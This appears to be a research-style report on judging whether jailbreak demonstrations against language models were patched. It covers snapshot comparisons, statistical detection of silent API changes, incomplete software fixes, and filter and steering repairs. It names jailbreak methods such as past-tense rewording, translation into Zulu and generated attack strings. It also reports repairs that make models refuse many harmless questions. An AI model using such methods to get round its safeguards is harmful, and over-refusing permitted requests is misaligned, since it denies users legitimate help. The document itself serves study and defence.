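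A lower score on a repeated test can come from a change in how a model formats its answers rather than a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 programming problems, told it to supply only code, and sent its answers straight to a website that runs and tests code. In March, 52% of the answers passed, and in June only 10% did. The June version was worse at following the instruction. It had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the website from running it. When the researchers removed everything that was not code, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed, so GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems.

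The first version of the same paper also reported that GPT-4's June snapshot did far worse than the March one at judging whether 500 numbers were prime. All 500 were prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found no decline. They thought both versions were guessing. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a test made up only of primes favoured the March version.

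In the revised paper, half of the numbers are prime, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that test, so the March version must have been doing more than guessing, at least with the revised paper's prompts. Those prompts told the model to reason step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version did not, and its answers were about four characters long. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the decline came from the June version not writing out its reasoning.

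This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument even though it counts against their account of the March version. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, strongly affects behaviour. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had seen no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out.

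The distinction matters for jailbreaks because a model that refuses a forbidden question may still be able to answer it. Shen and colleagues, for example, brought a capability out again by slightly rewording prompts. When a jailbreak stops working, the model's response to that input has changed, but the information it contains may be the same, just as ChatGPT still held training data that chatbot training had hidden.

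### Newer models and weaker models

In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues published a more recent comparison in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 published types of jailbreak to 60 malicious questions and tested them on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The jailbreaks generally worked less often on newer models, especially compared with older models from the same family. The researchers take this as a sign of better safety training.

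The attack methods were already public, and the researchers prepared the prompts with the help of two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini. Developers could have trained their newer models against these methods, so the results are better evidence about known attacks than about attacks designed specifically for the newest models.

Jailbreaks sometimes worked less often on smaller models than on larger ones, but Huang and colleagues warn against calling the smaller models safer. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a puzzle or spread it over many steps. A small model may be unable to follow the prompt and instead produce something incoherent or irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack even though the model never refused. A larger model can follow the instructions and give a harmful answer.

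In Chu and colleagues' older results, Vicuna, a small open model whose developers had added no specific safeguards, was the most vulnerable of the eight models tested. But when the researchers translated forbidden questions into Zulu, the attack succeeded only 18% of the time on Vicuna and 76% on GPT-4, presumably because Vicuna was worse at Zulu.

If a developer moves a chat product to a smaller, cheaper model, a complicated jailbreak may fail even though no one tried to stop it. This is another reason for outsiders to be careful when a demonstration stops working. They can test for this cause by using the same prompt to ask a harmless question, because a model that can't follow the prompt will also give a muddled answer to that question.

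Huang and colleagues also show how much a success rate depends on the judging method. They collected 330 responses to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals, and human reviewers found that only 73 fully answered the malicious question. The researchers then reran the judging methods from earlier studies, using GPT-4o mini for most of them. Chu and colleagues' method counted 305 of the 330 responses as successes, while Shen and colleagues' method identified none of the 73 that the reviewers had found.

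These are deliberately difficult cases, and Huang and colleagues chose the definition of success that their own method is designed to apply. Chu and colleagues' judge had agreed with human labels on 95% of 640 randomly picked responses. The disagreement matters less when one judge rates both versions of a model, unless the new version writes in a style that the judge handles differently. It is also unlikely to explain the collapse that Shen and colleagues saw in November 2023, since the harmless questions showed that the model was refusing outright.

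### Which report caused the change

Comparing snapshots can show only that a change happened between two releases. The June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 are 146 days apart, and OpenAI could have heard about the jailbreaks from many people in that time. Shen and colleagues published a first version of their paper in August. They reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but when they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

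OpenAI may have used the report anyway. It could equally have collected the prompts from Reddit and the other public sources where the researchers found them. One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's staff may also have noticed the prompts in ordinary use of the product.

Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's new systems for enforcing its usage policies made the November snapshot more resistant. They cite a statement about these systems from a November 2023 OpenAI announcement. But the announcement introduced GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that users can create, so it is weak evidence about a model in the API.

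Success rates are even weaker evidence of motive. A developer would start with the most popular jailbreaks whether it was worried about harm or bad press. In either case, it would leave its handling of plain questions unchanged if it wanted to avoid annoying ordinary users.

To find out whether a report made a difference, a researcher could collect a set of similar jailbreaks that all work and have never been public, then include only a randomly chosen half in the report, along with a full explanation of the weakness. If only the reported half stops working after the next release, the report is the most likely cause. If both halves fail, the developer has made a broader change, which the report may or may not have prompted. Shen and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their prompts were already public.

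## Detecting unannounced changes statistically

Researchers could compare the GPT-3.5 snapshots because OpenAI had given each version its own name. When a developer changes a model but keeps the name, an outsider has to detect the change from the model's answers, which vary between attempts even when the model stays the same. Statistical monitoring accounts for that variation by sending the same small request many times and testing whether the answers have shifted by more than they normally vary.

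### The one-letter test

The cheapest method uses the token probabilities that some APIs return with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. The API returns that token and a list of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates, each with its log probability (the natural logarithm of its probability). A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69.

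The letter was an arbitrary choice. It works because further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, typically changes numbers throughout the model, which slightly shifts its response to almost any input.

Log probabilities also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed. A provider processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. A tester therefore has to compare averages, as Chauvin and colleagues do.

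The tester collects the same number of answers in two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one answer's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2.

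A permutation test shows whether 0.2 is large for this model. The tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the period an answer came from doesn't matter, so the real S should be similar to those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. If only 1% do, ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

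Chauvin and colleagues tried the one-letter test on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Each version had been fine-tuned, had random noise added to its weights, or had some of its weights deleted. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test gave the altered one the higher score about 91% of the time, and it could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. A test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions did so 88% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the algebra test every hour would cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the one-letter test.

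The main obstacle is access. OpenRouter offers models from many providers, but only 23% of its working endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the test unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Inputs where two answers are nearly tied

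In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for what they call "border inputs" to APIs that return only text. For these inputs, the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities.

A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

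p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead over the other token's score and T is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, d is zero and p is 0.5 at any temperature above zero. Suppose a small update then raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 0.5025, and detecting that would take a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, p jumps to 0.99995. The model used to alternate between two answers and now gives only one.

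Most inputs are useless for detecting such an update. If the first token already led by 1, the model would choose it practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect with an ordinary input and extremely easy to detect with one whose top tokens are tied.

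Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in hardware arithmetic make them fairly common in practice. To find them, the researchers send very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. They found at least one on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later checks need only three answers to each. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year.

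The method still requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two endpoints because their models reasoned before answering and the API hid the reasoning.

Tests on longer passages of text are older and need more data. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia excerpts from two sources and measures whether texts from the same source resemble each other more than texts from different sources do. In this test, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. Such a difference shows that a provider was not serving the published model exactly, but not that it had changed anything during the test.

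### How often served models change

Chauvin and colleagues ran the one-letter test every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. This gave 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or about 375,000 hours. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 samples with the run before it and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

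They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The last column of the table converts some of the results into the chance of at least one change in 30 days, assuming changes occur randomly at a constant rate.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes a year | Chance of a change in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 17% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 14% |
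| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 10% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | Up to 3.5% |
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 7% |

The changes are only "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and another provider, Nebius, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

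These figures help a researcher who is using Bayes' rule to judge why a demonstration stopped working, because they help estimate how often it would break for unrelated reasons. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of at least one change is about 7% in 30 days (1 − e^(−0.86 × 30/365)) and 19% over a 90-day embargo. Many changes would leave a given jailbreak working, so the chance that a change of this size breaks it by accident in those periods is lower. One of the 37 changes, for example, was probably a superficial change to a tokenizer, since the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

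OpenAI could still sometimes change a model behind a fixed name, even though no such changes were observed. If the true rate were r changes a year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 years would be e^(−6.9r), which falls to 5% when r is 0.43. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.43 changes a year, or a 3.5% chance of a change in any 30 days.

Even that limit assumes that OpenAI's 19 endpoints change independently. If the company usually alters its whole serving system at once, watching 19 endpoints is little better than watching one, and the average endpoint was observed for less than five months. The result is consistent with Ted Sanders's statement that OpenAI does not silently change models in the API, but the record is too short to confirm it.

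The strict rule also misses small changes. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, far more than a light round of extra training would normally cause. A gradual change could also go undetected, because each comparison covers only neighbouring periods. The rate of 0.86 a year therefore includes only large, sudden changes, and a smaller one might still break a delicate jailbreak.

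The text-only method found changes more often. In that field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. They found changes on eight endpoints, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the shorter test gives a less certain figure and the two tests covered different sets of endpoints. At least one of the eight changes was public. Together AI's changelog records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. Changelogs are therefore worth checking before anyone calls a change silent.

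Most of these results concern open models that other companies host. Of the 37 changes in the one-letter study, 34 affected models with downloadable weights. Hosting companies may have more reason to change how they run such a model than a developer has to change its own flagship, so a researcher studying a closed model should give more weight to that developer's record of changes than to the overall average. The host still matters for closed models. The study flagged a change in GPT-4o on Azure but none in the models it tracked on OpenAI's own API. GPT-3.5 had also behaved differently on the two services in 2023.

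### Why the rates do not apply to chat products

All these rates come from APIs, and developers change chat products more freely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed much faster, six times in 47 days, counting reversals and fixes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers. It reversed or fixed the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April. Anthropic says none of them affected the API.

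A monitor on the API would have detected nothing during those weeks, while a researcher who retried a demonstration in Claude Code could have seen it fail, work again and then fail once more. A notice inside the product explained the lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic struggled to diagnose the other problems even with full access. Its own tests did not reproduce them at first, and complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. An outsider who sees a demonstration fail in a chat product should therefore assume a much higher rate of unrelated change than 0.86 a year. Nobody seems to have measured that rate in a comparable way.

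### Telling a filter from an update

The one-letter test can't detect some of the patches that matter most here. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a model that blocks only a reported jailbreak. The letter "x" passes through the filter and reaches the same model as before, so the log probabilities don't change.

This limitation becomes useful if the tester repeats the demonstration alongside the one-letter test. If the model starts refusing the demonstration but the one-letter results don't change, the developer has probably added a filter. If both change together, the developer more likely updated the model or the system that runs it. This is an inference from how the methods work. Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on altered weights, and nobody appears to have checked the combined test against a patch of a known type.

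Some evidence suggests that retraining a model on one kind of text can change how it responds to others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak could likewise alter its response to an unrelated letter.

If a refusal and a general shift appear on the same day, they probably have the same cause. At 0.86 general changes a year, the chance of one on any given day is only about 0.24%.

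The combined test would miss some patches. Developers can fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and all the methods Chauvin and colleagues compared had trouble detecting such changes. A developer could therefore teach a model to refuse a jailbreak without visibly changing the one-letter results. Unchanged results rule out a large general change but do not prove that the weights are the same.

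A general shift can also occur without new weights. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's system prompt alone can make text-based tests falsely indicate that the provider has substituted another model. If a developer adds an instruction to refuse certain requests, the one-letter results might shift as they would if the developer had retrained the model.

Even a real update may include a fix made in response to a report, since the developer may have held the fix for the next release. A simultaneous shift in other behavior is therefore evidence against a narrow filter, but it doesn't show that the report was irrelevant.

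Asking about many subjects can also reveal that a model has become stricter more broadly, as GPT-4 seems to have done in 2023. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025) repeatedly tested which of more than 400 social issues OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refused to write about. They found evidence of policy changes the companies had not announced.

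Monitoring has to begin before the researcher sends the report, and it has to use the same endpoint as the demonstration. A provider trying to hide a change could recognise the prompt "x" and keep returning old results for it. To make such evasion harder, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary-looking prompts. However, the test compares the answers with those of a trusted local copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. Chauvin and colleagues think evasion would be risky for a provider, because getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update.

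### Faults that look like patches

Some general changes are accidents. On 20 February 2024, four days after OpenAI moved its GPT-3.5 alias to a new snapshot, ChatGPT began producing nonsense. OpenAI (2024) traced this to an optimisation that caused calculation errors on certain configurations of graphics processors, which made the model pick slightly wrong numbers when choosing its next tokens. OpenAI then rolled out a fix.

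Such a fault can make a working jailbreak seem blocked, because the model responds with gibberish. It can also mislead someone testing an unusual prompt, who might take the gibberish for a discovery. When the gibberish stopped after OpenAI fixed the bug, they might mistake the fix for a silent patch of a weakness that the prompt had never exposed. Control prompts would reveal the mistake, because ordinary questions would produce gibberish too.

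The 2025 faults in Claude were harder to spot because they affected only some requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes one bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and had a greater effect from 29 August. Another affected some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September. Both bugs affected the API as well as the chat product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic eventually identified three bugs, and that commentators pointed to the difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of hardware.

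Users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a worse model at busy times. In a statement preserved by Willison (2025), the company denied ever doing this and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone". An outsider can't check the denial directly, but the dated account of which models were affected makes it more credible.

According to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their worst and went undetected for weeks. This kind of fault is hard to see in an average. Suppose each faulty answer shifts the log probabilities by 2 on average, always in the same direction for each token. If 16% of answers are faulty, the average moves by only 0.32, well below the 1.0 that the one-letter study required. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a text-only test for such mixtures, which counts unusual individual answers instead of averaging them. When a different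 model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on honest endpoints. But it too needs a local copy of the model for comparison.

For a closed model, the tester can repeat the demonstration after the developer reports that a fault has ended. If a jailbreak failed in late August 2025 and worked again in mid-September, that would fit the dates of Anthropic's incident, whereas a deliberate block would normally have stayed in place.

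## Patches that can be inspected

Monitoring can show that a closed model has changed, but not whether the change removed a weakness, because nobody outside the company can read the patch. People can often read patches to ordinary software, and researchers can write their own patches for open AI models and test how far their effects extend. Both settings give some idea of how often a patch removes the cause of a fault.

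### Comparing code before and after a fix

Open-source projects publish every change to their code, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a case from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel read a number from a disk and used it to decide how much memory to reserve, and a very large number could make the calculation overflow. The developers' first patch added a line that rejected any number above a maximum, so anyone who read the patch could tell that the old code had no upper limit.

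The code also shows that this patch was incomplete. The program stored the number in a format that allows negative values, so it could misread a very large number as a negative one, which would pass the check because it is below the maximum. Eighteen days later, the developers switched to a format without negative values. Nobody had publicly disclosed the flaw when the first patch appeared, but Qi and colleagues point out that the patch could already have given attackers clues.

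A silent software patch often confirms a bug because the flaw is visible in the old code, so readers don't have to infer it from the developer's decision to change something. The old version usually remains available, so a researcher can run the demonstration on both versions to check that the changed lines fix the bug. When a company keeps its source code secret, as Microsoft does with Windows, researchers can still compare the compiled programs from before and after an update.

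Linux developers have fixed serious flaws without marking them as security problems. Google (2023) mentions two that they fixed in the kernel without a CVE number, the identifier used in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Android phones use the same kernel, but nobody realized Android needed the fixes until attackers were already exploiting the flaws. A careful reader of the kernel's code could have found both flaws earlier.

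Readable code still leaves some questions open. In April 2020, Mozilla patched a memory error in its Firefox browser and reported that attackers had used it. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) doubted this because neither Stone nor Mozilla's engineers had found a way to trigger the error without shutting down the program. The patch confirmed a mistake in the code, but not that an attacker could use it. Readers can also pick the wrong change. Qi and colleagues found 127 catalogue entries that listed both the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it.

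Outsiders can't make this comparison with a closed model, because they have only its old and new answers. Even access to the weights would help less than access to source code does. Fine-tuning typically shifts a huge number of weights slightly, and no single weight can be read as a missing check. A filter might be easier to understand, but the developer keeps that private too.

### How often software fixes fall short

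Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws, reviews each year's zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone, who wrote several of the reviews, calls a patch complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch prevents all exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive one fixes the flaw everywhere it occurs, along with its variants. Stone often saw companies block only the route used to demonstrate the flaw.

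The table combines Stone's review of 2020 with Stone (2022), which covers 2022 up to 15 June, and Google's review of all of 2022.

| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of flaws already known | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Some of the fixes behind these figures were very narrow. After Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer in 2019, the original demonstration still worked, and the company had to release another patch that November. In June 2020, Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows handles printing, which had let attackers supply memory addresses of their choice. The patch replaced the addresses with offsets, or distances from a fixed point, so attackers only had to supply the offset of the same location instead. Microsoft released a more complete fix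 in January 2021.

Other variants appeared because developers later undid a good fix. A flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, was fixed in 2013 but reintroduced in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. A demonstration that works again after a long gap therefore doesn't prove that the original patch was superficial.

The 41% is a share of attacks, not of patches. Attackers have good reason to look for variants because an old flaw gives them a head start, so a few bad patches can lead to a large share of attacks. Google also thought the rise since 2020 might partly reflect defenders getting better at recognising variants. The share may have changed again since then, but exploited zero-days remain common. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues tracked 90 in 2025 and 78 in 2024 (*Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026).

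Qi and colleagues collected 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software, published up to May 2025, that had at least one public patch. Of these, 1,646 had more than one. The most common reason, in 830 cases, was harmless, since developers only had to apply a fix separately to different versions or projects. But in 641 cases, or 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities collected, an earlier patch was incomplete, and in 119 cases a patch introduced a new bug.

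This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only incomplete fixes that somebody noticed and recorded under the same catalogue entry. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, which involved 52 entries because a correction often had its own entry. Counting the patches under each entry would miss such cases. They also cite an earlier study's estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. For an ordinary software patch, 2.6% to 12% is a more sensible starting estimate than 41%.

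An incomplete fix can go unnoticed for a long time. In most of the 26 kernel cases, it took between 50 and 200 days for someone to notice, and in one it took more than four years. If nobody has found a way around a patch after two weeks, that is only weak evidence that the patch is good.

Liu and colleagues found three common causes. Developers sometimes fixed the visible symptom, such as a crash, without understanding its cause. Sometimes they understood the cause but overlooked similar code elsewhere, and sometimes they made a new mistake while writing the fix. A developer patching an AI model can fail in the same ways. The software rates are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, while the cause of a jailbreak may be spread across much of a model. Experiments on models give more direct evidence of how often such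 patches fail.

### Filters built from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how much a developer could do with a single example of a new attack. They used six types of jailbreak, including some that hid the request in a code and others that led the model towards a forbidden subject over several turns. They had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each type, then used these to build five kinds of defence. They tested the defences on GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

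The best defence was an input filter, a separate model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise jailbreaks. After it was trained on one example of each type, attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average. The researchers also tested altered versions that the filter had not been trained on, such as attacks that used a different kind of code from the examples. These succeeded 93.6% less often.

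The filter blocked few additional ordinary requests, partly because the researchers had adjusted it to keep its refusal rate steady. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all the imitations.

A different defence, which searched for patterns of characters in the text, also cut the success of attacks of the same types more than fifteenfold, using one example of each. But it did much worse than the fine-tuned filter on the altered versions. Two developers who receive the same report can therefore produce patches that both stop the demonstrated attack but differ greatly in how many related attacks they stop.

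All the altered versions still belonged to the six types that the researchers had used to build the defences. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as attacks move further from the examples a defence was built on. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a small Llama model to tell them apart. When trained only on the first month's data, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

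The researchers prevented most of this decline without new human labels by retraining the detector each week on its own classifications of new requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% on harmless requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with 95.8% for one that was not retrained.

This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of the jailbreaks in the collection came from 76 prompts on one website, which the researchers sampled according to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers who study a filter and design prompts to evade it could make it fail much faster.

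The retrained detector did badly against automatically generated jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two programs, one of them the method Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 14% of those from Zou and colleagues' method and 10% of those from the other. It had learned to recognize jailbreaks written by people, and the generated prompts looked different.

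Regular retraining can also mislead an outsider about why a demonstration stopped working. If a developer updates its filter every week with attacks from live traffic, the filter can start blocking a researcher's prompt because other users have tried something similar. This can happen even if nobody at the company has read the researcher's report or knows the prompt exists.

### Repairs to the model itself

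A developer can also try to repair the model. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied a known jailbreak in which the attacker puts a harmful request into the past tense, so that it resembles a question about history. They looked for the attention heads responsible, small units that help determine how the model uses earlier text. Some heads played a part only when the jailbreak succeeded.

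Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by just 4 to 13 percentage points, so the researchers trained a set of numbers that strengthened or weakened parts of each head's output. With these adjustments in place, they fine-tuned the model to refuse past-tense requests, which encouraged it to learn a way of refusing that did not depend on the faulty heads. They then removed the adjustments and kept the fine-tuned model.

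The researchers tested the repair on four open models. The last column of the table shows how often each model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Past-tense attack success, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, 8% | 28.9%, 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51%, 8% | 12.9%, 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38%, 19% | 70.5%, 88.0% |
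| OLMo 2 7B | 28%, 9% | 43.5%, 69.2% |

The attack became much less effective on every model but did not stop working completely on any of them. The researchers drew their training examples and their test from the same public set of harmful requests, so the results may overstate how well the repair works.

The repaired Llama model also became more resistant to two attacks that have nothing to do with tense. The success rate of Zou and colleagues' automatically generated strings fell from 15% to 1%, and that of an attack called LogiBreak fell from 30% to 15%. The repair may have reduced a weakness that all three attacks share. But the model had also become more than twice as likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it may just have become more cautious. Park and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

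Looking inside the model didn't fully settle what the repair had done either. Ten of the suspect heads no longer appeared among those involved in successful jailbreaks, but one still did. Some of the heads could also distinguish past from present tense slightly better than before. The model still detected the tense of a request, but the tense was less likely to stop it from refusing. Whether the repair removed the cause depends on how researchers describe the cause, even when they have all the weights.

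Ordinary fine-tuning gave a clearer example of a bad repair that can look successful. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on a mixture that was 30% past-tense refusals, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but the model also refused 98.5% of the harmless questions. An outsider who retried only the jailbreak and its variants would have thought the repair was perfect.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of side effect more systematically in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 harmful requests that open models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For each request, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten similar but harmless requests, five with the original's structure and five with its most alarming words.

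The researchers then tested four repairs that use activation steering. This technique changes the model's internal values while it is answering, in this case to push it towards refusing, and leaves the weights alone. The simplest repair, AST, pushes on every request. CAST pushes only when a request resembles known harmful ones, while AlphaSteer and AdaSteer vary the push from request to request. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

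| Repair | Original requests and harmful variants refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and AST were almost indistinguishable on harmful requests, but AST made the model refuse about half of the neighbouring harmless requests. CAST barely affected general knowledge but also made the model refuse many more of these harmless requests. Control prompts on unrelated subjects would therefore have missed most of the damage.

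A repair can be more selective. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5 3B refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of the similar harmless ones. The repairs were less effective on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, which refused 79.7% of the harmful requests with the best repair.

Canesse and colleagues fitted these repairs to hundreds or thousands of prompts, not a single example, and used variants of the same kinds to choose the settings, so success on close variants was partly built in. Another AI model labeled which answers were refusals, though its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample.

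Before any repair, the four smaller models refused between 18% and 40% of the requests in this test, even though each set began with a request that the model had answered. Many close variants of a working jailbreak fail even without a patch, which is another reason to try them before reporting.

### Judging a patch that outsiders can't read

A patch built from a few examples can also block close variants of the attack a researcher reported. Peng and colleagues achieved this with a filter that left the model unchanged, so an outsider who finds that the variants fail can't conclude that the developer fixed the cause. Patches to closed models have been both narrow and broad. OpenAI's first filter against the ChatGPT leak let Dropbox's variant through, while GPT-3.5's apparent safeguard of November 2023 also stopped many lesser-known jailbreaks.

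A good filter makes failed variants much less informative. The earlier example of variant tests assumed that each variant had a 30% chance of getting past a filter, so five independent failures raised the probability of a repair from 0.5 to 0.86. If the developer's filter is as good as Peng and colleagues' best one, each variant has only about a 6.4% chance. The filter would then stop all five with probability 0.936^5, or about 0.72, and five failures would raise the probability of a repair only to 0.58. Reaching 0.86 would take 27 independent failures, more than most researchers have variants to test.

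Variants that look entirely different are more useful because a filter is most likely to miss them. If they fail too, the tester should check whether the model has also started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. That would suggest the model has become more cautious in general, as the repaired Llama model may have.

An increase in refusals of harmless questions does not show whether the developer added a filter or retrained the model. Park and colleagues changed the weights and caused many such refusals, while Peng and colleagues' best filter caused few. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different questions, and Peng and colleagues' were ordinary requests rather than ones chosen to sound dangerous. It still shows that a patch that causes few of these refusals may be a filter, and that one that causes many may be a change to the model itself.

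## What developers say, decide and write into their rules

Retesting often can't show whether a developer filtered an attack or changed the model, but developers sometimes put part of the answer in writing when they confirm findings, close tickets, add warnings or set the terms of reward programmes. A developer's statement that a particular result is correct is much better evidence for that result than a silent patch. A generic warning may add no evidence beyond the patch it comes with.

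### A result that OpenAI checked

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that copies part of a closed model through its API. OpenAI agreed to the experiment beforehand and then compared the results with the real models.

The attack exploits a language model's last step, which turns an internal list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

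z = W × g(p)

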